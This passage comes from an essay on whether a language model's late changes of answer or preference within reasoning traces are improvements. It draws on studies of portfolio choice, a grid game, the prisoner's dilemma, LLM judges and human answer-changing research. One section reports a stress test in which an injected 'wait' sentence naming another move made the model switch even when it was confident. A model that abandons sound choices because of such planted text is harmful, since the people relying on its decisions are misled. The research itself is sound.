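The models also responded more strongly to the portfolios themselves after reasoning, so a larger bias does not necessarily decide more of their choices. But even relative to the weight each model gave to expected return, the bias grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2. The reversal in Qwen 3 is less striking given that, on randomly chosen pairs of portfolios, it already favoured the second option without reasoning, with a bias of about −0.97.

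Reasoning also changed the models' attitudes to risk. Llama and Ministral became over 40% less risk-averse, while Gemma and Qwen became about a quarter more risk-averse. Cautious and bold investors would disagree about which changes were improvements.

### Following a choice through the trace

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked choices within reasoning traces in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A planning program worked out the shortest route and could therefore mark every move as optimal or not. At up to 80 points in each trace, they made the model choose a move. The model's favoured move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace.

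They examined 46 decisions more closely and found 682 changes of favoured move. In 182 of them the model went from a poor move to an optimal one, and in 161 it went from an optimal move to a poor one. The rest made no difference to whether the move was optimal.

Within a single trace, gains and losses have to alternate, because a model that has just switched to an optimal move can't gain again until it abandons that move. These two totals can therefore differ by at most one per decision. If they include every change in the 46 decisions, the difference of 21 means that the model favoured an optimal move in 21 more decisions at the end of its traces than at the start. That is a large net gain for so few decisions, although the totals look almost even. Much of it probably comes from replacing an uninformed first guess, as with forced answers on maths problems.

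Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its surroundings at each point: whether there was a wall on each of its four sides, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with any of these answers switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 losses, the model abandoned an optimal move while all six of its answers stayed correct. These losses could be drift, but the questions don't cover the route ahead, so the model may have changed its move because it had miscalculated a path.

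In a further test, the researchers added a sentence to the trace that began with "wait" and claimed, without giving a reason, that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move if the move it originally made had a probability below 70% at that point. It switched 62.5% of the time even when the probability was 95% or more. A similar sentence that named no move changed the favourite in under 10% of cases.

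#### Scoring a choice by regret

Okcu and colleagues also score moves by expected regret, which uses the model's own estimated values in place of the planner's route. If g(s, a) is the value the model places on the result of action a in situation s, the regret of that action is:

regret(s, a) = max over all actions a′ of g(s, a′) − g(s, a)

If the model has incomplete information about its situation, the researchers average the regret over the possibilities. In their constructed example, moving right is worth 2.47 on average and moving up is worth 3.95. If the model were given its position before moving, choosing the best move for each position would be worth 5.34 on average. The regret of moving right is therefore 2.87, of which 1.48 comes from choosing right instead of up and 1.39 comes from the missing information about position.

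Over 3,194 decisions, average regret was 0.68 without reasoning and 0.58 with it. The part due to choosing against the model's own values fell from 0.47 to 0.27. These figures compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the researchers didn't calculate regret at points within the trace.

Regret could in principle score a preference without an answer key, but calculating it requires an estimate of what the model values. Okcu and colleagues estimated these values from the model's own moves, so a model that always walked away from the goal would appear to value distance from it and would have low regret. They also estimated values separately with and without reasoning, so the measure changed along with the choices. The estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it, compared with about 25% for guessing among four moves.

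#### Choices against an opponent

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against opponents with fixed strategies. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One opponent strategy, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move.

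After each sentence of the trace, the researchers forced the model to identify its opponent and choose a move. Their averages before and after the full trace give the following chances of defecting:

| Opponent | Best reply | Chance of defecting before reasoning | Chance of defecting after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | Defect | 34% | 94% |
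| Plays at random | Defect | 32% | 87% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 29% | 65% |

(The table omits a fifth opponent, which cooperates until the model defects once and then always defects. The best reply to it depends on whether that has happened yet.)

Reasoning moved the model towards defecting against every opponent in the table. This improved its play against three of them and worsened it against tit-for-tat. In a study with mostly tit-for-tat opponents, reasoning would have appeared to harm the model's choices.

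In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended with the wrong opponent, it had named the right one earlier. Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe these as retractions of a correct belief. Some of the earlier right answers could be lucky guesses, because the model had only five opponents to choose from and the researchers asked after every sentence. The evidence can also be ambiguous, since tit-for-tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects after a long run of mutual defection.

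The "best reply" in the table assumes that the model should maximise its own points, and the prompt did tell it to serve its long-run interest. Against an opponent that always cooperates, switching from cooperating to defecting raises the model's score from 3 to 5 but lowers the two players' total from 6 to 5. Someone who cared about both players would call that switch a loss. We can therefore use the payoffs to judge a choice only after deciding what the model should want, which is often the question in a preference task.

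### Models that judge other models' answers

Developers often use one model to judge which of two responses from other models is better. This task falls between maths and preference, because the test sets label the preferred response, but which is better can be partly a matter of judgement.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three small Qwen3 judges on three such test sets, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning brought the judges' choices closer to the labels mainly on maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes made the choices worse.

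The researchers then read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a calculation. It made little difference when the better response was obvious, and it did harm when the judge widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. In the choice between the clinic and the wells, a long trace could include both verification, such as checking how long the clinic's lease runs, and irrelevant considerations, such as which project has the nicer name.

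These results compare judging with and without reasoning, so they don't show whether a judge that changes its verdict partway through a trace usually moves towards the label. The largest judge had 8 billion parameters, and larger judges had less to gain from reasoning because they already did better than smaller ones without it.

### Would people agree with the change?

If there are no labels, a researcher could ask people which project they would fund and count a switch towards the majority's choice as a gain. But people may make the same mistake as the model. Suppose most of them skim the descriptions and choose the clinic because they can easily picture its patients. The test would then count a drift from the wells to the clinic as a gain, but not a switch to the wells by a model that read the details and found that the clinic's lease ends after a year.

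We also learn less from a majority when people are divided. Madur notes that people typically disagree about most of the scenarios on which the models disagreed. If 52% of people favour the wells and 48% the clinic, switching from the clinic to the wells raises the share of people who agree by only 4 percentage points. The researcher could record that figure instead of counting the switch as a full gain.

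Agreement with people is more relevant to what a model should recommend than to what it prefers. A model may prefer a project that most people would turn down, and switching towards the majority could then make its answer a less accurate report of its preference.

### Does the change survive rewording and reordering?

A researcher could swap the order of the projects, or reword the descriptions without changing the facts, and check whether the model still makes the same switch. Swapping the order would catch a model that moves to whichever project comes second, and is a sensible minimum given how much reasoning increased position bias in the portfolio test.

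Madur's results suggest that models pass simple rewording tests fairly easily. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten scenarios. With reasoning on, Claude and DeepSeek fell from ten to nine. Madur also varied details such as the nationality or age of the people in ten other scenarios. Reasoning reduced the number of these with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. So reasoning made verdicts slightly less stable on the first test and more stable on the second, but the differences are only one or two scenarios per model.

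A stable switch can still be bad. A model that always ends up choosing the option with the larger number would pick the wells in any order and wording, even if the description said they would run dry by summer. A good switch can also fail the test. If the rewording moves the lease to a footnote, the model may miss it and stay with the clinic, even though its original switch was sound.

Sometimes instability hardly matters because the options are almost tied. In the portfolio study, among seven models answering without reasoning, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 42% of cases when the two portfolios were equally good according to the model's own estimated preferences. A researcher should therefore record both which option the model picks and how strongly the model favours it.

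### Does the change fit the model's other choices?

Another test is whether a set of choices is free of contradictions. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity. Eleven of the twelve models in the portfolio study, including some with a strong position bias, passed this check at least 95% of the time.

A preference can pass the transitivity check without being a good one. The same study trained two copies of Llama 3.1, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other clearly averse to it. Both passed the check at least 95% of the time, although they would sometimes choose different portfolios. If a late change turned one of these attitudes into the other throughout a set of choices, the check wouldn't detect a problem.

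A good change can also create a contradiction. Suppose a model prefers the clinic to a school, the school to the wells, and the clinic to the wells. While comparing the clinic with the wells again, it notices the lease and switches to the wells. It now prefers the wells to the clinic, the clinic to the school, and the school to the wells, which is a cycle. The mistake is the older choice of the clinic over the school, which the model made without noticing the lease. Before counting the cycle against the switch, the researcher should point out the lease and repeat the other comparisons.

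### Does the change happen again?

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can end with different answers in different runs. If a researcher runs it many times and the model ends with the wells in nearly every run, the first switch wasn't a fluke. Ten runs are too few, because if 7 of them end with the wells, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

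A mistake can recur as reliably as a good decision. Over 50 games against tit-for-tat, the DeepSeek model defected more on average in later rounds than in earlier ones. Shen and Yao found something similar on factual questions, where fresh attempts by the same model often repeated its misreading. Conversely, if only one run in ten notices the lease, the switch in that run would look like a fluke, although it was the only run to use all the information.

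Reruns should start before the switch, or from the question alone. Okcu and colleagues showed their model a grid and part of a trace it had written for a different decision. When they forced a move, the model gave a probability of 60–67% to the move from the borrowed trace and only 13–17% to the move it had originally made on that grid. So if reruns keep the trace up to and including the switch, most will probably end with the wells whether or not the switch was sound.

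### Is the stated reason true?

Even when a preference has no right answer, the reason for changing it may contain a fact that someone can check. If a model switches because a clinic's lease ends after a year, a researcher can look for the lease in the question, and the switch deserves little trust if the model invented it.

But a model can make a bad switch by drawing the wrong conclusion from something true. In one of the games that Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran against tit-for-tat, the model had correctly identified its opponent and held that view for about 17 sentences. It then revisited its own defection in round 3, which was in the record. Within a few more sentences it had abandoned the right answer, and its chance of defecting began to rise.

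A false reason can also lead to a good switch. Suppose the person funding the project wants to reach as many people as possible, and the model switches to the wells because it misreads the number of people they would reach as 20,000 instead of 2,000. The switch is still good, because 2,000 people is more than the clinic's 300 patients a year.

The stated reason may not have caused the switch. Tirapongprasert and colleagues offer a way to test this. They remove one sentence at a time from a trace and measure how much the model's predictions for later sentences change. If removing the sentence about the lease didn't affect the switch, checking the lease would reveal little about why the model changed its choice.

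Some switches involve no factual claim to check. A model's only stated reason might be that helping many people a little matters more than helping a few people a lot. That is a judgement about what to value, so a fact check can't count for or against the switch.

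## Can rates from checkable tasks calibrate trust in changed preferences?

Rates from checkable tasks can't calibrate trust in changed preferences by themselves. They can help a reader judge a factual claim behind a changed preference and show how readily a model switches without finding an error, but they don't give a probability that the new preference is better. Human research gives further reason for doubt. People who change exam answers mostly gain from it, yet people who analysed their reasons for liking a jam agreed less with experts than people who didn't.

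### What the inference assumes

Suppose a model favours the clinic for most of its trace and then switches to the wells. Suppose also that 68% of its late changes on maths problems were good ones. A reader might conclude that the wells have a 68% chance of being the better choice. None of the studies described so far argues this way, so the premises and most of the objections below come from analysing the step and not from published tests of it. It needs three premises:

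- A new preference can be better or worse than the old one, and not merely different.
- The process that changes the model's answers in maths also changes its preferences.
- The signs of a good change mean the same in both settings.

Whether a preference can be better or worse depends on the question. If the person funding the project wants to reach as many people as possible, one choice serves that aim better. Even without an outside aim, a model that misreads the lease may choose against its own values. But if someone asks the model which of two shades of blue it prefers, and nothing depends on the answer, a switch may not be a mistake in any sense.

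There is a fairly good case that the same process produces changes of answer on checkable tasks and changes of preference. The same model, with the same weights, writes "wait" in both. Okcu and colleagues also have some evidence from inside a model. They grouped its sentence-by-sentence activations in the grid game by similarity, and several groups were more common where the favoured move changed. The same groups appeared whether the change was a gain or a loss, so they seem to reflect revising a decision in general. This makes it more plausible that one process serves many tasks, but it also means that detecting the process doesn't show that a change was an improvement.

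Training is the main reason to doubt that the process works equally well everywhere. In maths, an attempt that changes a correct answer of 24 to 28 loses its reward, so training should make such changes rarer. There is no such penalty for changing a preference from the clinic to the wells. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that weigh both sides, training could even encourage a show of doubt before a choice.

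Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about models that judge other models' answers. They note that open reasoning models typically learn to reason on problems with checkable answers, but developers don't explicitly train them to judge. They conclude from their tests that reasoning skill does transfer to judging. But reasoning helped their judges mainly on maths and code, which is consistent with the skill weakening on tasks less like the training problems.

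The premise about signs is the weakest. Each of the signs discussed earlier could mean something different when there is no right answer, although the last column here is conjecture:

| Sign | On a maths problem | On a choice of taste or value |
|---|---|---|
| The model names a fault in its earlier reasoning | A reader can check the fault against the question | The "fault" may only be a new emphasis |
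| The model backtracks near the end | It is often lost, and the final answer is more likely to be wrong | The options may be nearly tied, so either choice is fine |
| Other models reach the same answer independently | This is some evidence that the answer is right | The models may share a taste because they share training data |

### Why someone might use the rates anyway

Anyone who acts on a model's preference has to judge how far to trust it, but no one can measure error rates on questions that have no answer key. People who don't use a rate from checkable tasks usually rely on their impression of the trace, and a trace can make a bad change sound convincing. A rate measured on the same model at least describes how that model behaves when it reconsiders an answer.

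A poor record on checkable tasks also seems to give more reason to distrust a changed preference than a good record gives to trust one. Training rewards right answers in maths, so if a model's late changes are no better than chance there, it would be surprising if they were much better on questions where nothing rewarded good changes. A good record in maths, however, could come from training that didn't affect the model's preferences. A poor record doesn't support distrust if it comes from switching away from lucky guesses, as many losses on hard multiple-choice questions may.

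A rate measured on one task can look more precise than it is when applied to another. Rates from logic formulas would have overestimated models' accuracy on expert questions by tens of percentage points, and both of those tasks have answer keys. A maths problem has even less in common with a choice between a clinic and some wells, and a reader who applies a maths rate to that choice cannot find out afterwards how large the error was.

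### A different mix of cases, or signs with a different meaning

Rates measured on one task can fail to hold on another for two reasons. The new task may contain a different mix of cases, which a researcher can correct for by reweighting. The same sign may also go with good changes less often in the new task, and reweighting can't fix that. Statisticians usually call the first problem covariate shift and the second concept shift.

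In the invented figures below, a model's changes either name a fault or follow a bare "wait":

| Kind of change | Share of changes in maths | Share of changes in preferences | Share that are good in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a fault | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Follows a bare "wait" | 40% | 80% | 50% |

The overall rate is the average over the kinds of change, weighted by how common each kind is:

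P(good) = Σ P(good | kind) × P(kind)

In maths this gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. With the mix of changes found in the preference traces, it gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. The researcher only has to count how often each kind of change appears in those traces, so this correction doesn't require an answer key.

But the 56% figure is based on the assumption that naming a fault is as good a sign in preferences as it is in maths. If only half of the changes that name a fault were good, the true figure would be 50%. Only an answer key could distinguish the two cases, because the preference traces would look the same in both, with the same counts of named faults and bare "waits".

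Reweighting also works only if every kind of change appears in the maths traces. A model may switch to the wells because it has decided that helping many people a little matters more than helping a few a lot. The maths traces contain no changes of that kind to give more weight to.

In Reitich's experiment, Qwen 2.5 chose among four solutions to each of 200 school maths problems. When the original solution was listed first, Qwen kept it 93% of the time if it was right and 40% if it was wrong. These figures imply that a solution Qwen kept had an 87% chance of being right, against 26% for one it passed over. After Reitich shuffled the lists, the chances were 75% and 74%. Qwen's choice to keep the original no longer indicated whether it was right, even though the problems, the solutions and the judge were the same. Part of this loss of information is harmless, because in nearly half of the lists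 all four solutions gave the same answer, so Qwen could pass over the original without changing the answer.

The same experiment shows that moving away from a first choice helps only if a better option is available. In the 28 lists where the original was wrong and another solution was right, shuffling raised accuracy from 46% to 64%. In the 81 lists where the answers differed but none improved on the original, shuffling lowered accuracy from 72% to 59%. A model choosing between two equally good projects is closer to the second situation, except that switching does not make the outcome worse.

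Zhang and colleagues build reweighting into a method for deciding when a judge should reason. To prepare for unfamiliar questions, they train it on a deliberately pessimistic mix of their labelled examples. The weight of example i is proportional to:

exp((r̄ − rᵢ) / τ)

Here rᵢ is 1 if the judge's choice matched the label and 0 if it didn't, r̄ is the average, and τ sets how much more failures count than successes. At τ = 1, each failure counts about 2.7 times as much as each success. This weighting guards against a future with more hard cases. But every example keeps its label, so the method can't guard against a future in which the correct choice for the same comparison is reversed.

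Calibration can carry over to questions from a new source when they are of the same broad kind. For instance, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* trained a probe on trivia questions, and the probe was still better calibrated than the models' stated confidence on factual questions from other sources. All of those questions had answer keys, and a right answer meant much the same thing in each set.

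#### The missing starting point

To work out the chance that a particular change was good from correction and corruption rates, we also need to know how often the earlier answers were right. In the earlier example with rates of 10% and 2%, gains made up 68% of the changes that affected correctness when the model started at 70% accuracy, but only 21% when it started at 95%. On a preference task, nobody knows how often the model's first preference is sound. If it usually is, even good rates from maths would be a reason to stay with the clinic.

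### People change exam answers and preferences too

Psychologists have studied both changes of answer and changes of preference in people, so their research offers a rough test of the inference. If the two were equally good in people, it would be easier to believe the same of models.

Most answer changes on exams go from wrong to right, according to earlier research summarised in Kruger, Wirtz and Miller's *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005). In one of their own experiments, trained judges looked for eraser marks on the answer sheets from over 1,500 exams. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by two to one, according to The Manitoban's *Multiple choice exams* (2010). Yet 51 of the students, picked at random, overestimated how often their changes had hurt them. Kruger and colleagues attribute this to regret, because dropping a right answer prompts more "if only"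 thoughts than keeping a wrong one and so is remembered better. This supports measuring how often changes help instead of relying on impressions.

Later studies also find that changing an answer helps more often than it hurts. The largest, *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination* (Ouyang, Harik and colleagues, 2019), analysed the responses of 27,830 people taking a US medical licensing exam. In one hour-long block, candidates went back to 16 questions on average but changed only 1.4 answers. These changes produced 1.48 gains for every loss, and the ratio was almost the same in a second block. Ouyang and colleagues knew of only one published study that found changes harmful, and its authors retracted that result because of an error in the analysis.

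The size of the benefit varies more than its direction. Of the licensing candidates who changed an answer, 45% raised their score and 28% lowered it. In a study described in Tufts Now's *What's Best for Multiple Choice Exams?*, 99.4% of students benefited. So even among multiple-choice exams, a researcher could use results from one exam to predict the direction of the effect on another, but couldn't predict its size.

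Ability also mattered. The strongest licensing candidates made 1.58 gains per loss, against 1.28 for those who failed. If both groups had changed right and wrong answers at the same rates, the strongest candidates would have had the lower ratio, because they had more right answers to lose. They were presumably better at telling which of their answers to leave alone.

Bauer, Kopp and Fischer (2007), in *Answer changing in multiple choice assessment change that answer when in doubt*, tested whether encouraging students to change answers helps. They told 41 of 79 medical students in Munich, chosen at random, that changing an answer once when in doubt tends to help. Those students changed an average of 4.8 answers and gained 1.8 points from the changes, compared with 3.3 answers and 0.9 points in the other group, but the difference in points could be due to chance. Across both groups, a typical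 student gained points on 48% of first changes and lost points on 22%. Changing the same answer again achieved almost nothing, with about four gains and two losses on 27 questions.

A student's doubt about an exam answer is a useful sign that the answer may be wrong. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, students marked each answer as a "guess" or "known" during a real test. On the questions they were least sure about, their first answers were wrong more than half the time. Doubt about a preference may mean something else, such as that the person likes both options equally.

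#### Jams, courses and posters

The best-known evidence on preferences points the other way. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed the reasons for their feelings agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a teaching video on the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel give a correlation with the experts' ratings of about 0.6 without the analysis and under 0.2 with it.

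In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute makes the options seem more alike.

Experts' ratings are a doubtful standard for taste, since a person who likes a cheap jam isn't wrong to eat it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accept this objection and use people's own later satisfaction as the standard instead. They showed 43 women students two art posters and three humorous ones. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Then each could take a poster home.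 Among those who hadn't given reasons, 95% chose an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had.

About 25 days later, the researchers phoned the students to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and still liked it. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, even though they had rated their poster as highly as the other group did when they chose it. Their initial ratings therefore did not predict the later difference. Wilson and colleagues think people weigh the features they can easily put into words, choose on that basis, and later return to their usual way of judging.

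A reasoning trace consists entirely of words, so a model could conceivably have a similar bias. For example, "2,000 people" is easier to write about than the difference treatment makes to one patient. But this is only an analogy. A model has no separate experience of living with its choice for weeks, as people did with their posters, and nobody has shown that its first preference reflects a better, unspoken weighing of the options.

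#### How far the human evidence goes

If we treat the experts' ratings of jam as the answer key, someone who had applied the exam results to jam would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Second thoughts helped people on exams, but analyzing their reasons made their judgments of jam worse. This is a counterexample to the idea that a good record on checkable questions guarantees good changes of preference.

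Part of the gap, though, may come from prompting people to reflect rather than from the difference between facts and tastes. The exam-takers decided for themselves which answers to reconsider, while the experimenters told the jam and poster groups to give reasons for everything. The preference studies also compared separate groups instead of recording whether each person changed a first choice, so they can't give a correction or corruption rate.

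The evidence on preferences is also much thinner. The exam result has held up in many studies by different researchers. The course and poster studies support the jam result, but they come from the same research group, and the poster study was small. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* calls the jam experiment a famous example of the claim that people can think too much. *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, Dewey's review of a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, reports their view that much of the evidence for unconscious decision-making fails to replicate. That criticism applies to the wider field and doesn't settle whether the jam result would hold up, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on an experiment with 49 students.

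Knowledge of the topic may also matter. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people didn't. If models resemble people in this respect, switches on familiar and unfamiliar topics might deserve different treatment.

### Counting switches that follow no discovered error

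The rates have a more modest use that doesn't require a preference to be right or wrong. On checkable tasks, a researcher can count how often a model changes its answer without finding an error, and how those changes turn out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 late changes in maths, and in 30 of them it identifies no error and adds no new fact. Of those 30, 12 go from wrong to right, 12 from right to wrong, and 6 from one wrong answer to another. The model then has a habit of switching for no good reason. If it also switches its preference from the clinic to the wells without identifying an error or adding a fact, a reader could treat the switch as noise and ask the model again.

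This claim is about the model's steadiness, so applying results from checkable tasks to it takes fewer assumptions than applying them to a claim about which project is better. In the grid game studied by Okcu and colleagues, only 2% of the model's changes of favoured move coincided with a change in whether the facts it reported were right. The same model may well also switch preferences without learning anything new.

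The count could be too high if the model finds an error but doesn't mention it at the time. Okcu and colleagues looked at 753 decisions in which the text clearly settled on a move. In nearly all of them, the forced choice had settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. A researcher who reads only the lines around a written switch could therefore miss its cause.

The model's beliefs and choices are connected, even though they seldom change at the same moment. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict when the model would abandon an optimal move within the next three sentences. Adding the model's answers about walls, the key and the door raised their score for spotting these cases from 0.273 to 0.334, where 1 is perfect.

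### Separating the facts from the values

A preference often rests on a factual premise and a value judgement. Rates measured on similar factual questions can apply to the premise, but not to the value judgement.

In the switch from A to B, the model first assumes that the clinic will treat 300 patients a year for ten years. Near the end of the trace, it cites a line in the description and concludes that the clinic will close after one year, when its lease runs out. The wells would serve 2,000 people for ten years. Suppose that on reading questions with an answer key, 85% of the model's late changes that cite a line end in the right reading. This figure and the values below are invented.

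The value judgement is how much a year of clinic care for one patient is worth compared with a year of clean water for one person. Call this number k. Then, in years of clean water for one person, the projects are worth:

| Project | Value | If k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic open for ten years | 300 × 10 × k | 30,000 |
| Clinic open for one year | 300 × 1 × k | 3,000 |
| Wells | 2,000 × 10 | 20,000 |

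With k = 10, the clinic is a better choice than the wells only if it stays open. If the chance of closure is 85%, the clinic's expected value is 0.85 × 3,000 + 0.15 × 30,000 = 7,050, well below the 20,000 for the wells. The wells come out ahead whenever the chance of closure is above 37%, so the rate could be badly off and the switch would still make sense.

With k = 100, the clinic is worth 30,000 even if it closes after a year, so switching to the wells is a mistake however sure the model is about the lease. The wells are better with k = 5, even if the clinic stays open. The lease matters only when k is between about 7 and 67. Outside that range, a measured rate for the premise doesn't help the reader choose a project.

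Splitting the preference in this way also shows when the rates can't help. If the model had switched because it changed k from 10 to 3, no fact would have changed. Someone who thinks 10 was right will reject the switch, and rates from maths problems can't settle that disagreement.

<br>

Even the premise behind a switch may be less reliable than a neutral reading test would suggest. A model that already leans towards the wells may look harder for facts against the clinic than for facts against the wells. It might find the clinic's lease and miss a line about the wells drying up. If a switch depends on three independent premises, each 85% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only 61%.

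### An experiment that could test the transfer

The hardest step of the inference to test is the one from checkable questions to choices. A researcher could narrow the gap by using choices whose outcomes have been measured but are hidden from the model. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The researcher collects 2,000 pairs of new programs. Both programs in a pair do the same job and pass the same tests, but one runs clearly faster. The researcher times each program repeatedly on one machine and drops any pair where the difference might be noise. The model reads the code but can't run it. In separate runs, it answers three questions about each pair:

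| Question | What it resembles | Can a researcher score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which program runs faster? | An ordinary checkable task | Yes, by the timings |
| Which would you pick for a user who cares only about speed? | A preference with a stated aim | Yes, by the same timings |
| Which would you rather maintain? | A preference of the model's own | No |

All three questions use the same programs, so any difference in results between the first two comes from asking for a choice instead of a fact. The third also offers two options but has no answer key. Showing each pair in both orders would reveal changes of answer that depend only on position.

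Before looking at any of the timings, the researcher uses late changes on maths and ordinary coding problems to fit a formula, like the one described earlier, that turns signs into a probability. The researcher then freezes the formula and applies it to the program pairs. If its probabilities are well calibrated on both scored questions, the signs still mean the same thing on the program pairs. If they are well calibrated only on the factual question, then wording the task as a choice is enough to make the formula unreliable, and using it on real preferences would be unwise.

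If the predictions fail on the program traces, the researcher can find out why by reweighting the maths changes to match the mix of signs in those traces. This should correct the predictions if only the mix differs. If they are still wrong for changes with the same signs, those signs go with a different rate of helpful changes in the program traces than in maths.

The researcher could tell changes of belief from changes of value by borrowing a method from Okcu and colleagues, who asked their model factual questions in separate runs so that the answers wouldn't affect its reasoning. The questions here might be whether program A sorts its list inside a loop, or how many times program B reads a file. The researcher could then separate switches that follow a corrected belief from those where every belief stayed the same.

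If each pair appears in both orders, a question produces 4,000 traces. If 10% of them contain late changes, there would be 400 to score, enough to measure a 70% success rate to within about 5 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider because two changes on the same pair aren't independent.

Program speed is an imperfect test because developers may already reward models for writing fast code, which would make the task closer to maths than to taste. The researcher could add choices further from ordinary training, such as predicting which of two unpublished headlines attracted more readers. If the formula were less accurate for speed than for maths, and less accurate still for headlines, that would be a warning against using it for the model's own tastes.

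The question about maintaining a program would still have no answer key, but the researcher could check whether the traces for it contain the same signs in similar proportions, and whether the model switches without a stated reason more often than it does when asked about speed. A large difference would count against applying the rates from the speed question, while a close match would remove that objection but couldn't show that the changed preferences were better.
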